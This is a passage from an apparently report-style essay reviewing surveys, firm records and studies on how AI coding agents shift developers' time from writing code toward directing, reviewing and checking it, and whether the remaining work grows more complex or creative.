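Surveys are a more direct way to find out whether developers spend the saved time on better work. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software professionals every year, and its results on this question changed direction between 2024 and 2025.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on responses from nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. Among people with similar traits and working conditions, those who relied on AI more, trusted it more and turned to it more often said they spent a larger share of their time on work they considered valuable. The differences were small, and DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the year's results were "not a huge improvement". Heavier users reported as much friction (obstacles to their work) as anyone else. Like the Copilot study, the survey is mainly evidence about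 earlier tools, since 61% of respondents never used agents that work in the background.

The 2024 survey had found the opposite. DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) reports that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with 2.6% less time on valuable work. Time on toil, DORA's term for repetitive, manual tasks with little long-term value, hardly changed (up 0.4%). Yet heavier users felt more productive and were more satisfied with their jobs.

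DORA proposed a "vacuum hypothesis" to explain this. AI helps people finish valuable work sooner, which leaves a gap in their week, but it does little to reduce meetings and bureaucracy. This resembles the case with an elasticity of 0.5, in which coding gets faster and takes up less of the week. Spending a smaller share of time on valuable work would then not necessarily be bad, because people might be completing just as much of it.

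The hypothesis doesn't explain where the time went. People don't seem to have filled the gap with tedious work, because the share of time they spent on it didn't rise noticeably. They may have filled it with tasks that they considered neither valuable nor tedious, or they may have changed their minds about what was valuable. DORA interviewed ten developers in September 2024 and found that they called work valuable for five different reasons: it affected the world, earned them recognition, paid well, was worth doing for its own sake, or was fun. A developer who enjoys writing code and one who cares only about what patients can do on a clinic's website could give very different answers about how much of the same week was valuable.

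DORA attributes the reversal in 2025 to better tools and to people learning which tedious tasks to hand over. This is plausible, but the survey doesn't test it. The 2025 edition used a new measure of AI use and did not include time spent on tedious work among its outcomes, so we don't know whether that time fell. Each survey also compares different people at a single point in time, and developers who already had interesting work may have been keener on AI.

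Asking people to divide up their time from memory is also unreliable. Derek DeBellis, who led DORA's analysis, told DX, a company that measures developers' productivity, that researchers who need accuracy should ask on the same day. The surveys are good enough to show that heavy AI users don't feel overwhelmed by drudgery, but I would not put much weight on a difference of two or three per cent in either direction.

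### What company records show

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, have the data closest to a log of working time. They used 300 million records, including code changes, task progress and calendar entries, from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

After firms adopted agents, developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Autocomplete and similar assistants had smaller effects, most of them too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But neither kind of tool significantly increased the number of tasks or larger projects that firms finished. Chen and Stratton could rule out that agents increased finished work by more than 12%.

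Chen and Stratton tested whether developers were using the saved time to take on bigger tasks, an improvement that a simple count would miss. They trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average task had grown. This is evidence against developers having moved on to more ambitious work, though a task can become more interesting without taking longer.

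They did find more work in code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes were sent back for revision. There was no clear sign that firms used the time saved to cut staff. The number of engineers didn't change significantly, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to about 14%.

These records are better than memory for counting code and finished tasks, but they don't account for all of a developer's time. A calendar shows that a developer had a meeting at ten o'clock, but not whether she spent the following hour designing a system or waiting for a test to finish.

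DX (2026) reports similarly disappointing results from its customers' data. Its "innovation ratio", roughly the share of effort that goes into new features, has risen by only about one percentage point. DX thinks that meetings, interruptions, slow tests and review delays easily absorb the time that AI saves. It sells help with these problems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Chen and Stratton's finding on review is consistent with it.

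AI may also free less time for other work than people think. The Microsoft developers in Kumar and colleagues' study spent 11% of their week coding new features. That is between four and five hours of a 40-hour week, so a tool that halved it would free a little over two. Developers' own estimates have been far higher, but they are falling. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Atlassian, in which the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Ten hours is about twice what the Microsoft developers spent on new code. Such savings are possible because AI also helps with debugging, tests and documentation, but many of the earlier answers were probably too optimistic. Only 28% of developers in the 2026 survey noticed clearly less friction than before AI.

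Where the saved time goes seems to depend on how much else slows a team down. In a foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Gene Kim describes a trial at Adidas. Teams that could test and release their work independently gained 50% more "Happy Time", meaning more hands-on coding and less administration. Teams whose software was tied to the company's central business systems, where feedback was slow, gained little or nothing. This is one company's account, retold by someone who has written a book in favour of coding with AI. But it fits DX's report of a firm where cutting unnecessary meetings increased the flow of pull requests about twice as much as AI did.

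## From writing code to directing and checking it

AI saves developers time on coding, but they spend some of that time managing the AI tool. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, call this supervisory work and divide it into directing (telling an agent what to build), evaluating the result and correcting it. They argue that it is more than extra code review, because the directing happens before there is any code to review.

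### One task under supervision

Suppose the clinic wants its website to offer each cancelled appointment to the next patient on the waiting list, and a developer gives the job to an agent. Two studies of experienced developers show what she has to do next. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 people in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers spend about 40 minutes on their own tasks with their usual agents, then asked them to draw how they had supervised the work.

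She begins by specifying the task. "Offer the slot to the next patient" doesn't settle how long the patient has to reply, or whether someone waiting for a skin check should get a slot with the physiotherapist. A colleague would ask, but an agent may pick an answer, and pick a different one an hour later in another part of the program. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed therefore drafted plans with the agent first and cut large jobs into pieces that they could test separately. When the agent kept getting the task wrong, one of them wrote the central few lines by hand. They found it hard to tell how much detail an agent needed, or when explaining the job had become more work than doing it.

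She also has to supply context. Some developers maintain a file of standing instructions about the project and a list of things the agent must never delete, while others keep the default settings. Neither helps with knowledge that nobody has written down. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build AI agents for software work. One of them complained that the reasons for old code often exist only in a colleague's memory, which a model can't access. At the clinic, the receptionists may keep two slots free every Monday for emergencies but never have told the software firm.

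Once an agent starts, the developer can watch it or do something else. The developers in the Microsoft study rarely watched, probably because they had given the agents small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found it easier to stop an agent that had gone off course, rewrite the instructions and start again than to steer it back. Park and colleagues had to add a waiting stage to an older model of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which already had stages for planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

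The developer then judges the result. Many developers read an agent's changes file by file, as they would a colleague's, and one who worked on a large shared system approved every line. Reviewing an agent's code is slower than reading one's own. Another developer, who wanted to make a change about as small as a new font size, spent quite a while working out how the agent had built the page. Developers checked prototypes much less closely.

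They also took shortcuts. They accepted code that passed its tests, skimmed the agent's summary, assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and tended to trust it when they didn't know the subject themselves. Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations to having more code than anyone could read in full. But passing tests is weak evidence that code is correct if the agent wrote the tests too. If the agent wrongly assumed that patients have one hour to reply, its test will check for the same limit.

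If the developer finds a mistake, she can instruct the agent again or fix the code by hand. If the agent tries again, she has to review its work again, because it may have changed lines that were fine before. If it keeps making the same mistake, she can add a rule to the standing instructions.

Finally, she is responsible for the result. If the website texts forty patients about one free slot, the clinic will phone her firm, not the company that made the agent. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News and found wide support for the rule that developers are responsible for whatever they submit, no matter who or what wrote it. They searched for discussions of "AI slop", so the posts overrepresent people with complaints, but enthusiasts could accept this rule too.

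### How developers say their time has shifted

Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional developers who used AI assistants in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 eligible respondents and the second had 101, with 95 people in both. Respondents said whether they spent more or less time on each of six tasks when using AI, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning about the same. These are the averages for the 88 people whose answers Vella and Blincoe could compare:

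| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |

In the second survey, 82% of all respondents said they spent less time writing code with AI than without it, and 2% said they spent more. The share reporting less time was already 80% in the first survey, six months earlier.

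No single task changed significantly between the surveys, but the balance between creating and checking code did. Vella and Blincoe averaged each person's answers for the three creating tasks (designing, writing and refactoring) and for the three checking tasks (reviewing, testing and debugging). The creating average fell and the checking average rose. Although neither change was clear on its own, the gap between the two averages grew significantly, from 0.26 to 0.53 points in favour of checking.

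Developers in the second survey reported spending about as much time on checking as they did before AI. Their average for the checking tasks was 2.92, just below "about the same". Testing moved up more than any other task, but people still said on average that AI saved them time on it. Checking now takes up a larger share of their time because AI saved a lot of time on writing code and very little on checking it.

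This is puzzling because 69% of respondents said they spent less time on the six tasks overall. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the missing time went into supervisory work, which wasn't on the list. A developer who writes a prompt, reads the answer and asks again may not think of this as "reviewing code" or "testing". The respondents' comments support the idea, and one described the job as "mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way". But the survey had no question about time spent on prompts, so the missing time could also have gone into meetings or extra features. Respondents may also have meant either time per feature or time per week. Someone who now builds three features in the time two used to take could reasonably report spending less time or the same amount.

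All the respondents were continuing users of AI, and about four in ten lived in New Zealand. Most used Copilot or ChatGPT, and coding agents were only beginning to spread when the second survey closed. The results are therefore good evidence that developers felt the balance of their work shifting before agents became common, but they provide little information about how far it has shifted since.

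### Who does the extra checking

Records from shared projects can show whether faster coding by one person creates more reviewing for another. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot that officially supported only some programming languages. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, compared Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with Microsoft-owned projects in other languages, before and after the release.

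The tool made it easier for newcomers to contribute, which apparently left experienced developers with more code to check. After its release, the least active contributors made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Submitted code also needed 2.4% more rework before it met the projects' standards. The core developers, who were the most experienced contributors, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own.

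The 6.5% is the least certain of these figures, because its margin of error includes no change. Still, *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* reports a similar rise of about 6% in core developers' reviews, with a much smaller margin of error. Most of that increase came from more core developers taking part in reviews, while each one did only about 1.6% more.

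The 19% fall in commits is harder to explain by extra reviewing alone. Assuming each review and commit took as long as before, a 6.5% increase in reviews would account for the fall only if core developers had been spending about three times as long on reviewing as on coding. Reviews may have become slower, or core developers may have been happy to leave some of the coding to newcomers.

These results seem to contradict Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that open-source maintainers with free Copilot did more coding and less project management. The findings probably differ because of who had the tool. A maintainer who gets Copilot can write more code, but she has more to review when the people who send her changes get it. Outsiders could use Copilot to contribute to projects on either side of Hoffmann and colleagues' cut-off, so the comparison would miss any extra reviewing those outsiders caused.

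Chen and Stratton's records show that agents have added to reviewers' work inside companies too. More pull requests could explain why reviews took longer, but not why reviewers commented more on each change or sent changes back more often. The code itself had probably changed, or reviewers were reading it more suspiciously. Larger changes may be part of the reason. Lines of code rose more than pull requests did, which suggests that the average pull request grew by about 6%.

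At the software company Assembled, the median wait for a first code review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after the company adopted agents, according to its co-founder John Wang in *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026). Engineers told Wang that they felt much faster, but the company was merging only slightly more changes than before. One post that Baltes and colleagues analysed describes a team of six reviewers receiving 30 pull requests a day.

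Other posters complained about authors who submitted code they hadn't read, and some reviewers felt they were the first person to look at it. When an author doesn't evaluate the code, a colleague has to do it without having seen the instructions or the plan. The author often just pastes the colleague's comments into the AI tool, and so saves time mainly by shifting work to the colleague.

The kinds of task that employers assign have changed much less. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, classified 17 million task descriptions from 500 firms. Before AI, 54% of a worker's monthly tasks were of the kinds that AI helps with most, such as refactoring and changes to a website's appearance. After firms adopted Copilot or Cursor, that share rose by one percentage point. This is evidence against the idea that employers were moving developers from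 coding to strategy. But a task called "add a waiting-list button" looks the same in these records whether the developer writes the code or supervises an agent that writes it, so the figures don't measure how much supervisory work the task involves.

### Why human work gathers where AI doesn't reach

Checking can take up more of the week even if each check takes no longer than before. Suppose each feature for the clinic takes ten hours: two to agree on what the clinic wants, four to write the code, three to check it and one to release it. A developer who works 40 hours a week finishes four features. An agent cuts the writing time to 24 minutes per feature. Each feature now takes 6.4 hours, so she finishes about six a week, and her weekly checking rises from 12 hours to almost 19. If unfamiliar code makes each check take 50% longer, she finishes about five features a week and spends nearly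 23 hours on checking.

Demirer and colleagues looked for this kind of bottleneck in data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched people who adopted an AI tool with similarly active people from a year earlier and compared how their activity changed. Between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption, the combined effect of autocomplete and both kinds of agent was about 180% more commits, 50% more projects worked on and 30% more releases.

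They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage of production combines material from the stage below with human work. If the material from below grows by a factor A and the human work stays the same, the stage's output grows by this factor:

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to small changes in the material it receives from the stage below, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that material and human effort. Demirer and colleagues fitted both values to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines of code, and got a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25.

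With these values, the formula also shows what would happen if a tool produced unlimited code for nothing:

| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain in the model | Gain in the model with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 228% (starting point) | Unlimited |
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
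| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

In the model, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, roughly what autocomplete already achieves. Beyond that, a team can release more only if people do more work at the later stages or AI helps with them. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, more than the model allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues think this is because such agents also help with commits and pull requests.

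In the model, review strictly limits what agents can contribute. If agents open 30 pull requests and the team has time to check 12, the other 18 add nothing until someone checks them.

The figure of 0.25 is a rough estimate. Demirer and colleagues based it on the handful of results in the table's first column and assumed it was the same at every stage. They measured what developers produced, not the hours spent reviewing it, so the human bottleneck is their interpretation of the pattern. The pattern could also have other causes. AI tools may write wordier code, which would exaggerate the gain in lines, and a team with a monthly release schedule will publish twelve releases a year however fast it works. But the interpretation is more convincing alongside Chen and Stratton's records, in which reviews got longer.

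People who build agents describe the same shift. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 of them between February and May 2026. Sixteen said agents had made them faster at writing code, and none said slower. One had not written a line by hand in six months but had submitted more than 100,000 lines. They said their effort had shifted to other tasks. Lyu and colleagues distinguish tasks that were always there but less noticeable, such as agreeing on requirements and putting software into service, from tasks that agents have created, such as reviewing generated code and testing how agents behave. The interviewees are unusually heavy users, so their jobs may have changed more than most. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, but verification,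 review and security did.

AI tools are now moving into those stages too. *Agentic Code Review* cites a GitHub report that more than one in five reviews on its platform involve an agent. Assembled dealt with its queue by building an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes. Park and colleagues examined Reddit discussions and found developers handing parts of their supervision to other agents. If these reviewers work well, people will decide which checks they trust a machine to do and do the rest themselves.

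### Is checking skilled or routine work?

Checking code takes skill mainly because a reviewer has to notice what is missing. Baltes and colleagues quote a developer who found that AI-written code ended a security step too early and so skipped most of the checks on what each user was allowed to do. A reader who didn't know where those checks belonged would have seen nothing wrong. Tests catch only the problems that somebody thought to test for. An interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that the best senior developers stand out by their "taste", such as knowing where in a system to make a change, and that nobody yet knows how to measure it.

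Being responsible for the code also makes the work more demanding. A developer in the Microsoft study said colleagues made decisions in meetings assuming that he or she knew exactly how the code worked. Knowing only that the code passed its tests would not have been enough to answer their questions.

However, much of the work is repetitive and reactive. The developer reads what the agent has produced, rejects some of it, explains the problem and reads the next version. Splitting a job into small pieces makes each check easier but creates more checks that need little thought. Reviewers on Reddit complained that colleagues were using them as unpaid prompt writers. In Vella and Blincoe's surveys, average ratings of flow and mental effort fell slightly, but not significantly, over the six months.

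The shortcuts also suggest that people can get through a lot of checking without much expertise. One developer in the Microsoft study released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". The feature worked, but that doesn't show that a beginner in a language can reliably tell good code from bad. A faulty approval may go unnoticed for months, so an employer can easily mistake checking for routine work and give it to people who can't do it well.

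The skill needed to review code therefore depends largely on what the employer asks for. The woman with the checklist at the clinic's software firm does routine work. If the firm expected her to explain how each change would affect the rest of the booking system, she would need years of experience to review the same pull requests.

Directing an agent more clearly takes skill, at least when the task is unclear. Someone has to discover that the waiting list mixes patients who need different kinds of appointment, and decide what the website should do about it. Bainbridge considered watching an industrial process dull. Vella and Blincoe argue that supervising an AI tool is more active, because developers choose from one prompt to the next what to hand over. This described the assistants people used in early 2025 well, but it fits less well when an agent works alone for an hour and the developer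 comes back to a long pull request.

Automated review should make the remaining checks harder on average, much as automating the easiest tasks did in the five-task example. If software approves the new font sizes and corrected spellings, the developer at the clinic's firm will mostly see changes that could send a patient's details to the wrong person. She will have to know the booking system well to catch those, and knowing it well may become harder if she no longer writes any of its code.

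## Whether the remaining work is more complex or more creative

A developer's work can get harder on average just because an agent has taken the easy tasks. People who expect AI to improve the job usually also predict that developers will take on problems and ideas they wouldn't otherwise have reached. To test that, researchers have to find out what developers do with AI that they didn't do before, and whether any of it is difficult or original.

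### How researchers measure complexity and creativity

Some researchers rate the difficulty of tasks, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Others score how much a new project differs from earlier ones, sort work into types such as repairs and new features, or count the messages in which developers ask an agent for a plan before it writes code.

Two jobs for the clinic show how much these measures leave out. One is tracing the double booking, which took four days and ended in a standard fix. The other is thinking of a button that offers patients the first free slot.

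| Measure | Tracing the double booking (complex) | Thinking of the button (creative) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty rating | High | Low |
| Novelty score for new projects | None, because there is no new project | None, because there is no new project |
| Type of work | Repair | New feature |
| Planning messages | Possibly several | Possibly none |

The difficulty rating measures the complexity of the first job, but nothing in the table measures the creativity of the second. "New feature" comes closest, though it would also cover routine work such as adding another box to a form. Novelty scores work better for projects built from scratch. But creative work has to be useful as well as new, so researchers also need a measure of usefulness, such as how many people adopt the project.

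Difficulty ratings can also mislead when they describe what people ask an AI tool to do. If a developer gives harder jobs to an agent, the ratings will rise, even though her own work may get easier.

How hard the work feels is also an unreliable measure of its complexity. When the SAP developers studied by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues did development-heavy tasks, their mental load seemed to come from interacting with the AI tool, while their sense of productivity depended on the quality of its output. A simple problem can therefore be tiring if the agent repeatedly misinterprets instructions.

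### New work inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its own staff in *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions from February and August.

On average, staff estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped them with. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so the new work was about 16% of all their work, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. This assumes they meant the same thing by "work" in both answers.

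Some of the new work sounds creative. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem, and found having so much room to explore "more creative". But staff also mentioned nice-to-have extras such as tests, documentation and dashboards. In the session records, 8.6% of Claude Code tasks were "papercut fixes", small improvements that people usually put off, such as tidying badly organised code.

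Anthropic didn't ask how much of the 27% was original. The examples suggest that much of it was additional work that people already knew how to do but that hadn't been worth their time.

Staff gave Claude tasks that were boring, self-contained or easy to check, and kept high-level thinking and design decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. This division of work is close to what optimists predict, with people making the decisions and the machine carrying them out.

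The session records complicate this, because design and planning rose from 1% to 10% of Claude Code tasks between February and August. Staff may still have made the decisions, by asking Claude for possible plans and choosing among them. But coming up with the options is part of design, so at least some of that work was moving to Claude. These percentages are shares of Claude's tasks and don't measure how much planning people did without it.

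Anthropic also rated the complexity of the tasks in these sessions from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 3.2 to 3.8. A typical task at 3.2 was fixing an error in loading a Python module, while a typical task at 3.8 was building a caching system, which stores data for quick reuse. The number of actions Claude took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to about 21. This is good evidence that Claude was doing harder work, but the people weren't necessarily doing harder work too. An engineer who used to build caching systems and now approves Claude's may have an easier job.

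Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in finding that it makes work more ambitious. Its employees may share that interest, and they didn't answer anonymously, since the first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked for their names. Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated the benefits, and that those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. The 27% figure also depends on people guessing what they would have done without Claude. I would trust the study as evidence that new work exists, but not as a measure of how much there is.

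### New to the developer or new to everyone

Developers at Microsoft also report doing new work. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, invited 4,000 of them in August 2026 to say whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Three AI models sorted the 331 usable answers into categories that two of the researchers had approved:

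| What developers described | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Familiar work, done faster | 45.0% |
| Work that had needed skills, knowledge or capacity they lacked | 24.2% |
| Work they could have done but had never started | 12.7% |
| New work created by AI, such as directing agents | 12.4% |
| No specific task | 5.7% |

The question asked about new abilities, yet the largest group described doing the same things faster.

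The work that people would not have started without AI was often useful but not original. One developer had AI write a script to make tedious website updates, which took an hour. Writing the script without AI would have taken about 30 hours, and making the updates by hand would have taken 80, so without AI the developer would never have made them.

Generative AI has broadened some developers' jobs, but the software they build may be no more inventive. Some who had worked only on back-end code could now build user interfaces, which had been beyond their skills. This work may be challenging for them, but a colleague who has built web pages for ten years would find it routine.

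About 26 people, or 8% of those who answered, mentioned building prototypes or comparing several approaches. One developer now checks three or four approaches before committing, instead of choosing the first plausible one. These answers are probably the survey's best evidence of more creative work, because people can try ideas they would once only have argued about. But someone who built one prototype counts as much as someone who builds one every day, and the question was optional, so developers with nothing new to report may have skipped it.

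Some of the work AI creates is demanding too. Developers described deciding when an agent's work counts as finished and building systems to check it. One was writing a tool to split very large changes into pieces a reviewer could follow, because AI now helps people generate pull requests with as many as 90 files.

### Why junior developers might choose original projects

Developers may also turn to original work to advance their careers. Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, notes that many developers publish code partly to show employers what they can do. A steady stream of competent code used to be reasonable evidence of ability, but it is weaker evidence if anyone can produce it with Copilot. Developers who still have to prove themselves can therefore be expected to move to work that AI helps with less, such as starting an original project.

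Ye puts this argument into a model in which employers judge a developer by three things: what they already know about her, her code and her original projects. They give more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the reliability of the three is K, C and P, the weights are:

Weight on code = C / (K + C + P)

Weight on projects = P / (K + C + P)

AI makes code less reliable as evidence of a developer's skill, so employers give less weight to code and more to projects. This matters most for junior developers, because employers know little else about them.

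The developer earns current pay for what she produces, and her reputation affects her future pay. If A is how much an hour of coding effort produces, compared with 1 before AI, her returns to effort are:

Return to coding = A × (1 + weight on code)

Return to projects = 1 + weight on projects

Suppose C and P both start at 1, and K is 1 for a junior developer and 18 for a senior one. Copilot raises A to 1.2 but reduces C to 0.25.

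| Developer | Coding, before | Coding, after | Projects, before | Projects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| Senior | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The junior developer gains nothing extra from coding but gains more from original projects, so she shifts toward them. The senior developer, who already has a reputation, writes more code.

These results depend on Copilot making coding only slightly more productive. If A rose to 2, the junior developer's return to coding would be 2.22, well above her return to projects. A tool that doubles what an hour of coding produces always raises the return to coding in this model, however weak code becomes as evidence of ability. The model also assumes that AI doesn't help with original projects. Both assumptions suit the autocomplete tools of 2022 better than the agents of 2026, which can build a prototype in an afternoon.

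### What happened to juniors' projects

Ye tested the argument on the GitHub accounts of 26,026 developers who worked on the public projects of listed US companies. The data cover January 2021 to December 2023, 18 months on either side of Copilot's general release.

GitHub's public records don't show who used Copilot, so Ye asked ChatGPT to score how useful AI coding tools were for each programming language. Python scored 1 and the statistics language Stata scored 0.5. Ye then compared the quarter of developers whose languages had the highest average scores with everyone else. Ye classed developers as junior if they had been on GitHub for less than the median time.

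After Copilot's release, senior developers in the high-scoring group became 1.7 percentage points more likely to contribute code to a company project in a given month. The figure for juniors was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But neither group started more new projects, which fits poorly with a theory in which juniors put more effort into original work. Ye argues that their projects improved in quality instead.

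The main evidence for this is the change in the owning company's share price in the three days after it made a project public. By this measure, projects from all-junior teams in the high-scoring group became 14% more valuable. In a team of five, replacing one junior developer with a senior one would remove almost all of that gain. The same estimates imply that projects from all-senior teams lost about 40% of their value, and it is hard to believe an autocomplete tool could cause such a large loss. Most of the projects belong to large companies, whose share prices can move for many reasons in three days.

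Other developers also copied the all-junior teams' projects about 36% more often, which is better evidence that the projects were useful.

The evidence that the projects were more original is weaker. Ye had a language model rate each project's novelty from its description and topics, and separately compared the project's wording with that of the ten most similar projects from the previous year. The all-junior teams' scores rose on both measures, but neither rise was statistically significant. Juniors clearly gained more than seniors only on the wording measure, where an ordinary program can score high if its description is unusual.

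Ye also matched about half of the developers to their LinkedIn profiles. Juniors in the high-scoring group became 1.4 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given quarter, compared with an average of 4%. Those who had started projects before Copilot were more likely to move up when they changed firms, and the others were more likely to move down. This fits the theory, but the differences between the two groups are too uncertain to show that original projects mattered.

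*When Generative AI Devalues Quantity Signals* (Ru, Tang and Wang, 2026) found that low-skill users of online programming platforms moved to more difficult problems after generative AI arrived, while highly skilled users pulled back. The move to harder problems came only from people without outside credentials. The study suggests that career concerns may lead people to harder work rather than more original work.

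Both studies are about work that potential employers can see. A developer at the clinic's software firm who designs an ingenious waiting list can describe it in an interview, but nobody outside the firm can inspect the code. Ye points out that career-driven behaviour may be unusually common in public projects, while productivity gains may stay in private code. The developers Ye counts as juniors were mostly mid-level, with several years' experience, so the results may not apply to people in their first job.

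### Why two studies disagree about juniors

Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Among open-source maintainers with free Copilot, coding rose most for those with newer accounts. Ye suggests that the two samples differ too much to compare. Ye's developers had been on GitHub for an average of 2,690 days (over seven years), compared with 706 days (under two years) in the earlier study. Even the longest-standing developer in the earlier sample, at 1,420 days, would probably count as junior in Ye's.

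A sample in which nobody has an established career can't show whether people with established careers behave differently. But this doesn't explain why developers with the newest accounts increased their coding most, when Ye's model predicts that the least established developers will hold back.

A better explanation may be that Hoffmann and colleagues studied people who ran popular projects. These developers already had a public reputation, even if they had joined GitHub recently, and in Ye's model reputation is what frees a developer to write more code. They also chose their own work, while Ye counted contributions to projects owned by companies.

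### Planning before delegating

Records of what developers ask agents to do show more directly how their work is changing. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes research by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, who studied tens of thousands of developers at 1,000 organisations. In nearly two thirds of their first messages to the agent, developers asked it to write code. In the rest, they asked it to explain an error, interpret existing code or draw up a plan.

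More experienced developers were slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, each extra standard deviation of work experience raised the likelihood by 1.6 percentage points. A developer two standard deviations above the average would therefore be only about 3 points more likely to ask for a plan first than one with average experience.

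LeadDev reports that experienced developers asked for more help interpreting code, but RDEL reports that they asked for less, by 0.8 points for each standard deviation of experience. RDEL's version is more specific and makes more sense, since experienced developers should need fewer explanations.

Developers who planned first also accepted more of what the agent produced. Planning may have improved the results, or better developers may both plan more and write clearer instructions. The comparison is between more and less experienced developers, and the experienced ones presumably planned more even before agents existed, so it doesn't show that agents have made anyone's work more strategic.

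Sarkar later worked with Cursor on a study that followed 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Melas-Kyriazi reports the results on Cursor's website in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*. Low-complexity messages rose by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%. Developers first used better models to do more of the same kind of work, then began to give them more complex tasks four to six weeks later. Messages about architecture (how the parts of a system fit together) rose by 52%, compared with 15% for messages about the appearance of screens.

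This is some of the strongest evidence for more ambitious work, but it comes from a company that sells the agent, and it counts messages rather than finished tasks. A hard task that took twenty messages would count ten times as much as an easy one that took two. Chen and Stratton's company records, which cover most of the same months, showed no sign that the average task had grown. Both findings could be right if developers were doing much the same jobs as before but letting agents handle more of the difficult parts.

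*More Than Productivity?* (Tang, Zhao and Karahanna, 2026) concludes that agents move developers from carrying out work toward making the decisions that come before it. Those decisions can be complex without being creative. For example, a developer building waiting-list software for a clinic has to decide whether a patient gets one hour or two to accept a slot, and what happens if the text message arrives at night.

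### A boundary that keeps moving

Studies of the work left to people go out of date as agents improve. Many of Anthropic's staff called the line between the work they kept and the work they delegated a "moving target", and they redrew it as the models improved. One engineer compared this with learning to trust Google Maps, first on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute. In addition to the rise in design and planning, the share of Claude Code tasks that involved building new features grew from 14% to 37% between February and August 2025.

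Staff chose which tasks to give Claude, so the increase may reflect changes in how teams used it as well as better models. Either way, Claude regularly did work in August that staff had mostly kept from it in February.

Tasks that people now think of as their own may not stay that way for long. In a later analysis of Claude Code use, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months, while people used the agent more for running software, analysing data and writing documents. People who knew more about the subject still got more work out of Claude with each instruction, and they got what they wanted more often.

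Developers also don't hand tasks to agents strictly in order of difficulty. One engineer at Anthropic usually didn't bother using Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes. If the developer at the clinic's software firm worked the same way, she would be left with some difficult design problems and some small jobs that were quicker to do herself than to explain to an agent.

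## How using AI affects a developer's own skills

Developers who give most of their coding to an agent and keep the hard design problems probably learned to solve those problems partly by writing code. If they stop writing it, their existing skills may fade, and they may never properly learn new ones, such as another programming language, because the agent does the part that takes effort. The evidence on learning is much better than the evidence on skill loss, mainly because an experiment on learning can take an hour, while an expert's skills may take months or years to fade.

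### Output and unassisted skill

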